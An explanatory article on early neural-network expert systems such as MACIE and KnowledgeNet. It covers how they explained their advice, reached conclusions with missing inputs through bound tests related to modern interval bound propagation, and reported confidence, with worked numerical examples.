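# Explanations, confidence measures and questions to the user in neural-network expert systems

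## Why neural expert systems needed to explain themselves

A neural expert system is a program that gives specialist advice, such as a medical diagnosis or a decision on a loan application, and keeps its knowledge in a trained neural network instead of in hand-written rules. Researchers and companies built the first of these systems between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, and writers at the time often called them "connectionist expert systems". Existing rule-based expert systems could show the user, on request, the rule they were applying. A network cannot do this unaided, so anyone who replaced the rules with a network had to find another way to explain the advice. Without reasons, a doctor or loan officer has little ground for accepting or rejecting it.

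### A program that could answer "why?"

The best-known rule-based system is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began developing in the early 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, part of the project's own history, describes the two main parts it shares with other expert systems. The knowledge base holds medical knowledge, mostly as if-then rules, and the inference engine applies those rules to the patient. William Clancey, who worked on the project, reproduces rule 543 in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981). Under this rule, if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

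The numbers are certainty factors, which the medical experts assigned by judgment on a scale from -1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). When two rules support the same hypothesis with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as x + y(1 - x), so each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1. Another MYCIN rule links a very low white blood cell count to *E. coli* with a factor of 0.75. If both rules applied to one patient, the combined factor would be 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.85.

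That 0.85 is a certainty factor, not a probability. The factors in a rule need not add up to 1, and Clancey notes that in many rules they combine how likely something is with the costs and benefits of acting on it. Certainty factors still became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Edward Shortliffe, whose dissertation grew out of MYCIN, later favoured belief networks, which are based on probability theory. He and Heckerman argue in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that these overcome many of the certainty-factor model's limitations.

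MYCIN works backwards from its goal. To find the organism responsible, it collects the rules that conclude something about organisms and tries them. Each condition in a rule becomes a new goal with its own rules to try, and eventually MYCIN has to ask the doctor a question.

When MYCIN asks a question, the doctor can type WHY. In a session Clancey prints, MYCIN asks whether the patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. After the first WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed, and shows the rule that connects the two. The second WHY moves one step up the chain of reasoning, to whether Smith has received corticosteroids. The third reaches rule 543 and the organisms causing the infection, and MYCIN lists which of the rule's conditions it has already settled.

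HOW works in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to the rules and answers that produced it. If the doctor asks how MYCIN knew that Smith had not received steroids, the program cites rule 395 and the last question it asked before drawing the conclusion. The explanation facility was fairly simple. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) recounts that it grew out of a debugging aid that printed the current rule in English. The builders then had the program keep a record of the rules it used, and WHY and HOW are two ways of tracing through that record.

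The project's first grant application, from October 1973, lists explanation as an aim alongside the consultation program. The practical motive, according to *Methods for Generating Explanations* by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, was that both experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

### What the rules left out

Clancey found the limits of this approach when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. His standard example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight years old. The reason is that the drug binds into growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could print the rule for a student but could not give this reason, because nobody had included it in that rule or any rule behind it.

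Knowing the reason for a rule matters most in unusual cases. An expert who understands that the rule is there to prevent discoloured teeth can set it aside when a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work. Without that reason, a reader cannot tell whether an exception would be reckless.

Some of what a trace did show was also misleading. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it considers alcoholism. This clause spares the doctor a silly question about a child and is not evidence about the infection, but in the printed rule it looks just like the medical conditions. The order of questions can mislead too. MYCIN tries the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it often asks one question before another only because one rule has a lower number. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, also count the difficulty of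 getting a coherent argument out of many linked rules among MYCIN's main shortcomings.

It may have been unrealistic to expect much more, since human experts also struggled to explain their rules. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they followed themselves, the physicians very often could not, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches an idea they already accept, such as that black teeth are undesirable. The right depth therefore depends on who is asking, but a fixed rule is the same for everyone. Clancey later built NEOMYCIN, which also stores the strategy behind its questions, and Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that reasons from causal rules and adapts its explanations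 to the user.

Southwick summarizes the critique as "shallow rules give shallow explanations". It also applies to several neural expert systems, which justify their answers by printing if-then rules as MYCIN did. Such a rule can describe the network accurately without explaining why the condition and the conclusion are related.

### From rules to weights

Builders turned to neural networks because rules were slow and expensive to write, not because networks gave better explanations. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, notes that extracting rules from a human expert and then debugging them was widely considered the most expensive part of building an expert system. He illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary lemonade factory that makes its own water from hydrogen and oxygen. Two gauges monitor the hydrogen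 supply. One is wrong 15% of the time and the other 25%. Whoever writes the rule must decide whether it should report a hydrogen fault when one gauge shows a problem or only when both do, and with what certainty factor. Either way, the rule still ignores the power and temperature readings, which a hydrogen failure would also disturb.

A network consists of units and learns from example cases with known answers. Gallant's *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples* codes each input to a unit as +1 if true, -1 if false and 0 if unknown. The unit multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. Its output is true if the total is above the threshold of zero and false if the total is below it.

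Suppose a unit decides whether a patient has some disease. It has a bias of -1 and weights of 2 for fever, 2 for a rash and 5 for a high white cell count. A patient with a fever and a rash but a normal white cell count scores -1 + 2 + 2 - 5 = -2, so the output is false. If the laboratory has not yet reported the count, that input is 0 and the total is -1 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the output is true, though a normal count would reverse it. Neural expert systems test whether missing inputs could still overturn an answer. Learning adjusts the weights and the bias until the unit gets as many of the example cases right as possible.

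A single unit is easy to read, but it cannot compute some simple functions. Suppose an alarm should sound only when exactly one of two gauges reports a fault. With bias b and weights v and w, the unit would need both b + v - w and b - v + w to be above zero for the alarm to sound in those cases, and adding these shows that b must be positive. To keep the alarm silent when the gauges agree, it would also need b + v + w and b - v - w to be below zero, which means b must be negative, so no choice of bias and weights works.

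Hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the final answer, get around this. If x and y are the gauge readings, one hidden unit computes -1 + x - y, which is above zero only if the first gauge alone reports a fault. Another computes -1 - x + y, which is above zero only if the second gauge alone reports one. An output unit with a bias of 1 and a weight of 1 on each hidden unit is then true whenever either hidden unit is true.

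Here the hidden units have an obvious meaning, because a person designed them. After training they usually have none that anyone chose.

### What builders gained and what they lost

Gallant trained a network for the lemonade factory in about a minute of computer time. It had one output unit for each of eight faults and one for normal running. On test cases with noisy readings, drawn so that important faults came up more often, it averaged about 810 correct answers out of 1,000. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 513. Gallant doubted that anyone could build a comparable system by hand, but he reports no attempt to do so, so the results show only that the network did better than guessing. The network can diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, provided the other readings fit the pattern. That may well be correct, because the gauges are so unreliable,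 but no operator would accept the diagnosis without an explanation.

Solar flare forecasting allowed a direct comparison between a neural network and a rule-based system. THEO, an expert system built by researchers in Boulder, Colorado, forecast flares with about 700 rules and took more than a man-year to develop. *A Connectionist Expert System that Actually Works*, by Bradshaw, Fozzard and Ceci, describes a network that was trained on the same database and running in less than a week. It forecast flares at least as well as THEO and took a few milliseconds per forecast, compared with THEO's five minutes or so.

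The week of development time somewhat understates the work behind the network. Its inputs were the ten categories of solar data that THEO already used, so others had already worked out what matters in a sunspot. The saving was still large, but Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledged a drawback. Writing the rules for a rule-based system also provides the basis for its explanations, whereas the network could not easily offer explanations until someone could interpret what it had learned.

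Hidden units make a neural network's output harder to explain. Levey points out in *Neural network having expert system functionality*, a patent for the San Diego company HNC, that in a network without hidden units, a weight shows directly how strongly an input raises or lowers the output. With hidden units, the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, and the network becomes largely a black box. This was a commercial problem for HNC because one of its applications was lending, and lenders have to give reasons when they turn somebody down.

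### Three systems, four jobs

The earliest of the three main systems is MACIE ("matrix controlled inference engine"), by Stephen Gallant of Northeastern University in Boston. He applied for a patent and presented the method at a conference in 1985. MACIE was a general-purpose tool for building diagnostic and classification systems from examples. It justified its conclusions with if-then rules "even though there are no such rules in the knowledge base", which Gallant found amusing.

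KnowledgeNet was HNC's commercial product, built on Curt Levey's method. It was designed to add expert-system abilities to already trained networks, including networks with hidden units and continuous outputs. The European filing, *A neural network with expert system functionality* (1992), dates the first US application to July 1990, and Levey received the US patent in March 1995.

Yoichi Hayashi of Ibaraki University in Japan presented his fuzzy neural expert system in 1990. It diagnoses four disorders of the liver and bile ducts from a patient's sex and nine biochemical tests, and Hayashi developed it using the records of 536 hospital patients. The system is called "fuzzy" because it grades inputs and rules in words, such as "very important" or "possibly true". In *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules*, Hayashi builds on Gallant's type of network but wants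 all of its knowledge stated as rules. He could not get those rules by reading the weights one by one, because the weights into the hidden units are random whole numbers between -10 and +10 that training never changes.

All three systems had to do four jobs that MYCIN's rules had made comparatively easy. They had to reach a conclusion, often before all the inputs were known. They had to state their confidence in it without certainty factors supplied by an expert. They had to work out which missing input would be most useful to ask for, whereas MYCIN followed its chain of rules to the next question. Finally, they had to justify the conclusion to the user without a rule to show, as MYCIN had.

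## Deciding when some inputs are unknown

At the start of a consultation, the user rarely has every test result. A neural expert system therefore has to check whether the available results are enough to give an answer. MACIE does this with a short calculation for each unit, comparing the total from the known inputs with the most that the missing inputs could change it.

### The test for a single unit

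Gallant computes two numbers. The known sum, K, is the bias plus the weighted sum of the known inputs. The unknown sum, U, is the sum of the absolute weights of the unknown inputs. If the absolute value of K is greater than U, the unit is true when K is positive and false when K is negative. Otherwise the unit stays undecided.

The unit in the earlier example has a bias of -1 and weights of 2 for fever, 2 for a rash and 5 for a high white cell count. With a fever and a rash but no laboratory result, K = 3 and U = 5, so the output is undecided. If instead the patient has a fever, the laboratory reports a high count and nobody has looked for a rash, then K = -1 + 2 + 5 = 6 and U = 2. The unit's output indicates that the patient has the disease, and looking for a rash could not change that.

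Each unknown input will turn out to be +1 or -1, so it will add or subtract its weight. Together the unknown inputs contribute between -U and +U, so the final total lies between K - U and K + U. The total must therefore be positive if K is greater than U, and negative if K is less than -U.

For a single unit, the test also detects every case in which the known inputs determine the answer, as long as the unknown inputs can take any combination of values. When the absolute value of K is smaller than U, setting every unknown input to the value that opposes K reverses the answer. If the two are equal, the total can be zero, and Gallant's unit is then neither true nor false. The margin is the absolute value of K minus U, which is 4 for the patient with the high count and -2 for the one without a laboratory result.

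A conclusion settles which answer the network will give, but that answer may still be wrong. Gallant's lemonade network made mistakes even with all its gauge readings, and concluding early from some of them does not correct those mistakes. The test also treats every known input as correct, so it can reach a firm conclusion from a faulty gauge reading.

### Passing conclusions through a network

One unit's conclusion may be an input to another. MACIE goes through the units in order. Whenever it reaches a conclusion, it stores the value as +1 or -1 and sets what Gallant calls the "again flag". If the flag is set at the end of a pass, MACIE clears it and goes through the units again with the new values. It stops after a pass that produces no new conclusions. Every repeat requires a new conclusion, so the process has to end.

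This is safe for the whole network because each value MACIE passes on to the next unit is the one the earlier unit would have had with complete information.

Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas, in *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability* (2001), give an example small enough to check by hand. They trained six units on the eight example cases of a medical problem that Gallant had made up, with imaginary diseases and drugs. They call the units "neurules" because each one can be read as a rule with a weight on every condition. Their program uses the same K and U test as MACIE but applies it to the units in a different order.

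| Unit | Bias | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supercilliosis (disease) | -0.4 | hair loss 3.6, swollen feet 3.6, red ears -0.8 |
| Namastosis (disease) | 1.4 | dizziness 4.6, sensitive aretha 1.8, hair loss 1.8 |
| Placibin (drug) | -2.2 | Placibin allergy -5.4, Supercilliosis 4.6, Namastosis 1.8 |
| Biramibio (drug) | -4.0 | hair loss -3.6, Namastosis 3.6, Supercilliosis 2.8 |
| Posiboost (drug), rule 1 | -2.2 | Biramibio -2.6, Placibin 1.8 |
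| Posiboost (drug), rule 2 | -2.2 | Placibin -1.8, Biramibio 1.0 |

Posiboost has two rules, and the program recommends it if either is true. With these weights, that happens when the patient should get exactly one of the other two drugs. Computing this takes more than one unit, as with the two-gauge alarm.

The consultation starts from one fact, that the patient has hair loss. For Biramibio, K = -4.0 - 3.6 = -7.6 and U = 3.6 + 2.8 = 6.4. This is enough to rule out the drug before the program has diagnosed either disease, because even a patient with both would score -1.2.

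The program then passes this result to the two Posiboost rules. In rule 2, K = -2.2 - 1.0 = -3.2 and U = 1.8, so the rule is false. In rule 1, K = -2.2 + 2.6 = 0.4 and U = 1.8, so the rule is still undecided. Posiboost now depends only on Placibin.

Next the program asks about swollen feet, red ears and Placibin allergy, and all three answers are no. Supercilliosis scores -0.4 + 3.6 - 3.6 + 0.8 = 0.4, so the patient has it. For Placibin, K = -2.2 + 5.4 + 4.6 = 7.8 and U = 1.8, so the program recommends it. Rule 1 for Posiboost then reaches 2.2. The patient gets Placibin and Posiboost, and the program never asks about dizziness or sensitive aretha. It also does not determine whether the patient has Namastosis, because that no longer matters.

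However, the test can overlook a conclusion when the network has several layers. Suppose another patient has no hair loss, no swollen feet and no Placibin allergy. These findings rule out Supercilliosis (K = -7.6, U = 0.8) but leave Namastosis open (K = -0.4, U = 6.4). Placibin has K = -1.4 and U = 1.8, and Biramibio has K = -3.2 and U = 3.6, so the test leaves both drugs undecided.

Placibin and Biramibio both depend on whether the patient has Namastosis. If the patient has it, each drug scores 0.4 and both are true; otherwise both are false. Posiboost requires exactly one of them to be true, so it is false whatever the remaining answers are. The test cannot detect this because it treats Placibin and Biramibio as two separate unknowns. Both Posiboost rules have K = -2.2, with U = 4.4 in the first and 2.8 in the second, so both stay undecided. Treating the drugs as separate never leads the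 program to a false conclusion, but it may lead to unnecessary questions.

### Choosing between competing outputs

Some systems have to pick one answer from several, such as the most likely fault in a machine. They choose the output with the highest total, even if that total is below zero, so testing each output against zero doesn't work. In his 1987 paper, Gallant compares outputs in pairs instead. His example has three outputs and three inputs, and the only known input, V2, is true.

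| Output | Bias | Weight on V1 | Weight on V2 | Weight on V3 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | -1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | -2 | 2 | -1 | -5 | -3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | -4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7. V1 has a weight of 2 for G2 and 3 for G3, and V3 has weights of -5 and -4, so each can change the gap by at most 1. Together, the missing inputs can reduce the lead by no more than 2, so G2 cannot win.

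Computing a separate range for each output would not have shown this, because the ranges overlap. G3 can end anywhere from -3 to 11 and G2 from -10 to 4. But G2 reaches 4 only when V1 is true and V3 is false, and in that case G3 reaches 11. Gallant's comparison accounts for this by applying the K and U test to the difference between the two outputs. Each input's weight in that test is the difference between its weights for the two outputs.

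G1 could still win, because it trails G3 by 3 and V1 and V3 could change that gap by 1 + 9 = 10. If V3 is true, G1 leads G3 by 6 and wins. If V3 is false, G3 leads by 12. Either way, V1 cannot affect the result.

### Ranges instead of true and false

Levey's KnowledgeNet had to work with networks in which a hidden unit can take any value between, say, -1 and +1, and an input can be any number, such as an income. A hidden unit in such a network may be partly settled: its value might be certain to lie between 0.4 and 0.9. Levey therefore keeps a low bound and a high bound for every unit and works forward from the inputs:

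1. For a known input, both bounds equal its value. For an unknown yes/no input they are -1 and +1. For an unknown number they are the ends of an assumed range.
2. To get a unit's lowest possible sum, start with the bias. For each positive weight, add the weight times the low bound of the input or unit it comes from, and for each negative weight, add the weight times the high bound. Swapping the low and high bounds gives the highest possible sum.
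3. Apply the unit's transfer function, the curve that turns its sum into its output, to both sums. The results are the unit's own bounds, which go into step 2 for the next layer.

In a small example network, each unit applies the S-shaped function tanh, which keeps its output between -1 and +1. One input, x, is known to be 1, and the other, y, is unknown and lies between -1 and +1. The first hidden unit has the sum 0.5 + x + y, which ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, so its output lies between 0.46 and 0.99. The second has the sum -x + 0.5y, which ranges from -1.5 to -0.5, so its output lies between -0.91 and -0.46. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. Its lowest possible sum is 0.46 + 0.46 = 0.92 and its highest is 0.99 + 0.91 = 1.90, and tanh turns these into about 0.73 and 0.96.

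If the decision threshold is 0, the answer "true" is a conclusion because even the low bound is above 0. "False" would be a conclusion if the high bound were below the threshold. In every other case, the decision is only tentative.

Levey tried this on a loan network with thirteen numerical inputs and three hidden units. The network reached the conclusion "approve" for an applicant with two missing values, and the applicant did repay the loan. When Levey kept only the eight values from the credit report, "approve" became a tentative decision.

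Levey allows any bounded transfer function, but the third step requires one that never falls as its input rises. The S-shaped curve in the loan network meets this condition, but a bell-shaped curve does not. If the sum can be anywhere from -1 to +1, the bell-shaped curve has the same height at both ends and a peak in between, so evaluating it only at the two bounds would miss the peak.

The guarantee is weaker than with MACIE's true-or-false inputs because it depends on assumed ranges. For each unknown number, the user can choose the range from the variable's minimum to its maximum, or the mean plus or minus r standard deviations. A real value can fall outside either range. With r = 2 and a bell-shaped distribution, about 5% of values do, and for some lopsided distributions the share can approach 25%. A smaller r produces more conclusions but makes each one less safe. So a loan "conclusion"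 means that no missing value within the assumed ranges could change the decision, and it might not hold for an applicant with an exceptional income.

Levey's bounds are tighter than simple yes/no bounds for inputs with several named values, such as a region of the country. The network represents four regions by four inputs, of which exactly one is +1 and the rest are -1. With weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, treating the inputs as independent would give a contribution between -6 and 6. Levey instead tries each region in turn and gets 0 for the first and -4 for the others, so the range is only -4 to 0. For competing outputs, however, he compares separate ranges, and the winner's low bound must be above every other output's high bound. With only V2 known, that method would have kept G2 in Gallant's example.

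### Why the ranges become too wide

Suppose two hidden units, h1 and h2, both copy an unknown input x, which lies between -1 and +1, and the output is h1 - h2 + 0.5. The hidden units are always equal, so the output is always 0.5. Levey's method uses only the range of each hidden unit, -1 to +1. It gets a low bound of -1.5 by combining h1 = -1 with h2 = +1, and a high bound of 2.5 by combining h1 = +1 with h2 = -1, although neither combination can occur. With a threshold of 0, the output is always above the threshold, but the system cannot determine this because the bounds lie on either side of 0.

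Placibin and Biramibio caused the same problem for the Posiboost rules. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) calls it the "dependency problem", in which the method treats each appearance of a variable as a new variable. The problem is milder in the small tanh network. The method bounds the network's output sum between 0.92 and 1.90, but trying the possible values of y shows that the sum stays between about 1.37 and 1.67.

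Levey's procedure is essentially what researchers now call interval bound propagation. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that it is also known as interval arithmetic. It is one of the simplest tools for neural network verification, in which researchers try to prove that a network's output meets some requirement for every input in a given range. A typical use is to prove that no slight change to a photograph's pixels can change how a network classifies it. Like the missing answers in a consultation, the pixels can take any value within a given range.

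The method often represents each range by a midpoint and a half-width. A layer multiplies the midpoints by its weights and adds the biases, and it multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights, as in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). In MACIE, an unknown input has midpoint 0 and half-width 1, and a known input has half-width 0, so the unit's sum has midpoint K and half-width U.

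*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks the method as the fastest of the main ones but with the loosest bounds, which often become useless in deep networks. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

The bounds are exact, however, if no weight is negative and no transfer function ever decreases. The network then gives its lowest output when all inputs are at their lowest values and its highest output when all are at their highest. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) shows this layer by layer. These conditions limit the network, because raising an input can never lower its output.

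### What exact answers cost

Carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers can narrow the ranges. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes symbolic methods that do this by expressing each unit's bounds in terms of the original inputs. In the copying example, h1 and h2 both become x, so they cancel and the output is 0.5. Curved or kinked transfer functions do not reduce to simple formulas, so these methods enclose them between straight lines, which leaves the ranges somewhat wider than necessary.

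Splitting into cases resolves what is still undecided. For the patient with the undecided Posiboost rules, if Namastosis is true, both other drugs are true and each Posiboost rule scores -3.0. If Namastosis is false, both other drugs are false and each rule scores -1.4. Posiboost is therefore false whether or not the patient has Namastosis.

The number of cases can double with every split. In a small system, a program could try every combination. The six symptoms of the invented diseases allow only 64, and the eight lemonade gauges allow 256. But 30 missing yes/no answers allow more than a billion.

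No known method is fast for every network. A unit with a bias of 2 and weights of 1, -1 and 1 computes "x or not y or z", and an output unit can check that many such statements hold at once. Deciding whether any inputs make that output true means solving the Boolean satisfiability problem, which no known method always solves quickly. The benchmarks of the 2026 verification contest include 100 networks built from such formulas. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the answers are known in advance, so the formulas can expose errors in the verifiers.

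Verifiers do much better in practice than in this worst case. The best ones compute improved bounds and split into cases only where the bounds leave the answer open. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its team built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample, computes bounds and then stops. It settled 1,551 problems. The gap is wider for proofs that a requirement always holds, which an expert system needs to draw a conclusion. SuperSimple produced 544 of these and the winner 1,982. Part of the gap comes from case splitting and part from hardware, since the winner ran on a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not. But SuperSimple's bounds are tighter than Levey's, so his method would probably prove even less on networks like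 these.

Exact checking can still be slow. In the same report, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems from six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%, and on 14% of the problems from the worst network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, called neural network verification an open problem, as does the 2026 report.

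These networks are far larger than the expert systems of the 1980s and early 1990s. Levey's loan network uses 42 weights, so a current verifier could almost certainly check it exactly while the user waits. When a system with a large network has to repeat the check after every answer, quick but loose bounds are still a sensible first step.

Even a mathematical proof may not quite cover the program that people run. Computers round most fractions, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that a verifier computes its bounds for one order, and the deployed network may use another. Gallant's networks largely avoid this problem because their weights are whole numbers, which a computer can add exactly.

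### Filling in an average

A simpler way to handle a missing input is to fill in a typical value and run the network as usual. Levey makes decisions this way. He usually replaces an unknown number with its mean, and he replaces an unknown yes/no input with 0. He uses the bounds only to check whether the decision is also a conclusion.

The value used for an unknown input can decide the answer. For the patient with a fever, a rash and no white cell count, using 0 for the missing count gives a total of 3, and the answer is "true". If only 10% of all patients have a high count, the average value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (-1) = -0.8. Using that average gives a total of 3 - 4 = -1, and the answer is "false". But patients with a fever and a rash may be quite different from the average patient. If 60% of them have a high count, their average is 0.2, the total is 4, and the answer is "true". The K and U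 test leaves the unit undecided in all three cases.

Replacing an unknown input with its average can be especially misleading in networks with hidden units. Suppose a network raises an alarm when a patient's temperature is too high or too low. The average temperature is close to normal, so the network will never raise the alarm when the reading is missing, even if half of the patients without a reading are seriously ill. Bounds would include both extremes and show that the missing reading matters.

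Filling in a value has the advantage of always giving an answer. When the missing information will never arrive, or a decision cannot wait for it, "undecided" is little help to a doctor who has to choose a treatment. A decision based on averages may then be the best available, provided the system labels it as tentative.

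## Saying how sure the system is

Suppose a system gives a doctor a diagnosis marked "90%". She could take the figure to mean that further tests are unlikely to change the answer, that the network's output is far above its threshold, or that nine out of ten such answers are right. A system can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. MACIE's score and KnowledgeNet's two percentages deal with missing data and distance from the threshold. They don't measure how often the answers are right, which can be determined only by comparing the answers with actual outcomes.

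### MACIE's likelihood

MACIE gives every variable a likelihood between -1 and +1. Anything known or concluded gets +1 if true and -1 if false, and an unknown input normally starts at 0. For an undecided unit, Gallant uses this formula:

likelihood = (bias + sum of each weight × the likelihood of its input) ÷ (sum of the absolute values of the bias and all the weights)

The sign is MACIE's best guess. The size is what Gallant calls a "rough approximation" of the confidence in that guess.

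The unit has a bias of -1 and weights of 2, 2 and 5. For the patient with a fever and a rash but no white cell count, the numerator is -1 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the denominator is 1 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 10. The likelihood is 0.3, and the best guess is "true".

The final answer depends on the missing count. If 60% of patients with a fever and a rash have a high count, the network will eventually answer "true" for 60% of them. If only 10% do, the network will usually change its best guess from "true". The likelihood is 0.3 in both cases because the formula does not include how common a high count is.

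The scale is also uneven. If all the missing inputs have a likelihood of 0, an undecided unit can never score above 0.5, but its likelihood jumps to 1 as soon as it reaches a conclusion. The limit is 0.5 because the unit's known sum cannot exceed the unknown weights, or the unit would already have reached a conclusion, and it cannot exceed the bias and the known weights combined. Those two amounts add up to the denominator, so the smaller of them is at most half of it. A doctor who reads 0.45 as "a bit less than even" has misunderstood the score, which is close to the highest such a unit can get while undecided.

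In a network with several layers, some likelihoods are used to calculate others. For the earlier patient with no hair loss, no swollen feet and no Placibin allergy, the likelihood for Namastosis is -0.4 ÷ 9.6 = -0.04. Using that value in the formula gives -0.11 for Placibin and -0.24 for Biramibio, which both depend on Namastosis. The two Posiboost rules then come out at -0.27 and -0.45. These look like weak leanings towards "false", but Posiboost is already certain to be false for this patient, which the K and U test also failed to detect.

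A user can also influence the likelihood directly. In Gallant's example, a doctor who suspects poblanocosis, an invented disease, can give it a minimum likelihood of 0.75, which makes MACIE look into related treatments sooner. This is a reasonable way to direct the questions. But if the doctor later treats a high likelihood as independent evidence for the disease, she is counting her own suspicion twice.

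When MACIE runs out of useful questions without reaching a conclusion, it can display the likelihoods of the possible answers. These likelihoods are good enough for a best guess, and Gallant claimed no more than that.

### Certainty and Decisiveness

Levey reports two percentages, certainty and decisiveness. Certainty is based on the low and high bounds, the limits of what the output could become once the missing inputs arrive. Decisiveness is based on the current output. In the formulas below, T is the decision threshold, and "min" and "max" are the lowest and highest values the output unit can produce. Each result is multiplied by 100.

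| | Decision is "true" | Decision is "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | (low bound - min) ÷ (T - min) | (max - high bound) ÷ (max - T) |
| Decisiveness | (output - T) ÷ (max - T) | (T - output) ÷ (T - min) |

Certainty reaches 100% when the decision becomes a conclusion, and stays there. When several outputs compete, Decisiveness is the winning output's lead over the runner-up, divided by the full range from min to max. Levey calculates Certainty by subtracting the highest upper bound among the other outputs from the winner's lower bound, dividing the result by the full range and adding 1.

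In the loan case, the conclusion to approve, reached with eleven inputs known, had a Certainty of 100% but a Decisiveness of only 13.4%. The tentative approval based on the eight credit-report values had a Certainty of 47.4% and a Decisiveness of 10.1%.

The loan network's output runs from -1 to +1. If the threshold is 0, the output was only slightly above it both before Levey removed the three extra values (0.134) and after (0.101). The low bound, however, fell from above 0 to -0.526, so the missing values could now turn the approval into a clear refusal. A single confidence figure would have combined these two changes. A loan officer who sees them separately knows that the application was borderline in both cases and that, in the second, it is also worth asking for more information.

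The network's Decisiveness was usually below 40% on the test cases, so a value of 13.4% was not unusual. The percentage is more useful for comparing applicants than as a grade out of 100.

Levey describes Certainty as a guide to how likely a decision is to survive further information. The formula does not measure this likelihood, because the bounds show only the worst possible outcome, not its probability. For example, an output unit might apply tanh to 0.4 + 0.45y, where y is an unknown yes/no input. With y set to 0, the output is 0.38 and the decision is "true". The lowest possible output is about -0.05, so Certainty is 95%. But if y turns out to be -1 in nine cases out of ten, the decision will be reversed in all nine.

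Certainty can also be far too low. In the earlier example of two hidden units that copy the same input, the sum is always 0.5, but the method only bounds it between -1.5 and 2.5. If the output unit applies tanh, the lower bound on its output is -0.905 and Certainty is 9.5%, even though nothing could change the decision.

Decisiveness is also uneven when the threshold is not in the middle of the range. If a cautious lender raises the threshold from 0 to 0.5, an output of 0.7 gives "approve" with a Decisiveness of 40%. An output of 0.3 is just as far from the threshold but gives "decline" with only 13%, because the formula divides the first distance by 0.5 and the second by 1.5.

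### Wrong with every reading available

When every input is known, Certainty is always 100% because no further input could change the decision, but the decision can still be wrong. In the lemonade factory, Gallant's network scored about 810 out of 1,000 with readings from all eight gauges, so almost one answer in five was wrong, and waiting for more data would not have helped.

Most of these mistakes were unavoidable. Each gauge is wrong between 5% and 25% of the time, and all eight are right in only about one case in four. In *Bayesian Assessment of a Connectionist Model for Fault Detection*, first presented at a workshop in 1988, Gallant (2013) calculated the best score any system could achieve. He used the true fault frequencies and error rates to find the most probable fault for each of the 256 possible combinations of readings. Choosing that fault every time is right in 82.8% of cases.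 On 5,000 new cases, this rule got 4,119 right and the network got 4,030. Better training could have added about two percentage points, but faulty gauge readings cause the errors in the remaining 17% of cases.

Gallant also trained a network on noise-free readings. It diagnosed every noise-free example correctly, while the network trained with noise got only 90% of them right. On noisy cases, the network trained without noise did worse than the other, scoring only about 750. A builder who tested both only on noise-free readings would have chosen the network that did worse on noisy ones.

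Even the better network's score of 810 does not predict how often its diagnoses would be right in the factory. Gallant considered a hydrogen fault 20 times as important to detect as normal running, so he included 20 times as many examples of it as its real frequency would give. Hydrogen faults make up 20 of every 78 test cases but would occur in only 1 of every 50 real inspections. Everything would be working in 40 of those 50 inspections, so a system that always answered "normal" would be right 80% of the time in the factory while missing every fault.

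An average can also hide particular readings on which the network does much worse. For example, the network diagnoses a hydrogen fault when both hydrogen gauges read normal and the other six readings fit the pattern. A broken fuel cell would produce exactly these readings if every gauge worked, but a hydrogen fault would produce them only if both hydrogen gauges were wrong. A hydrogen fault is therefore only (0.15 × 0.25) ÷ (0.85 × 0.75) = 0.059 times as likely as a fuel cell failure to give these readings.

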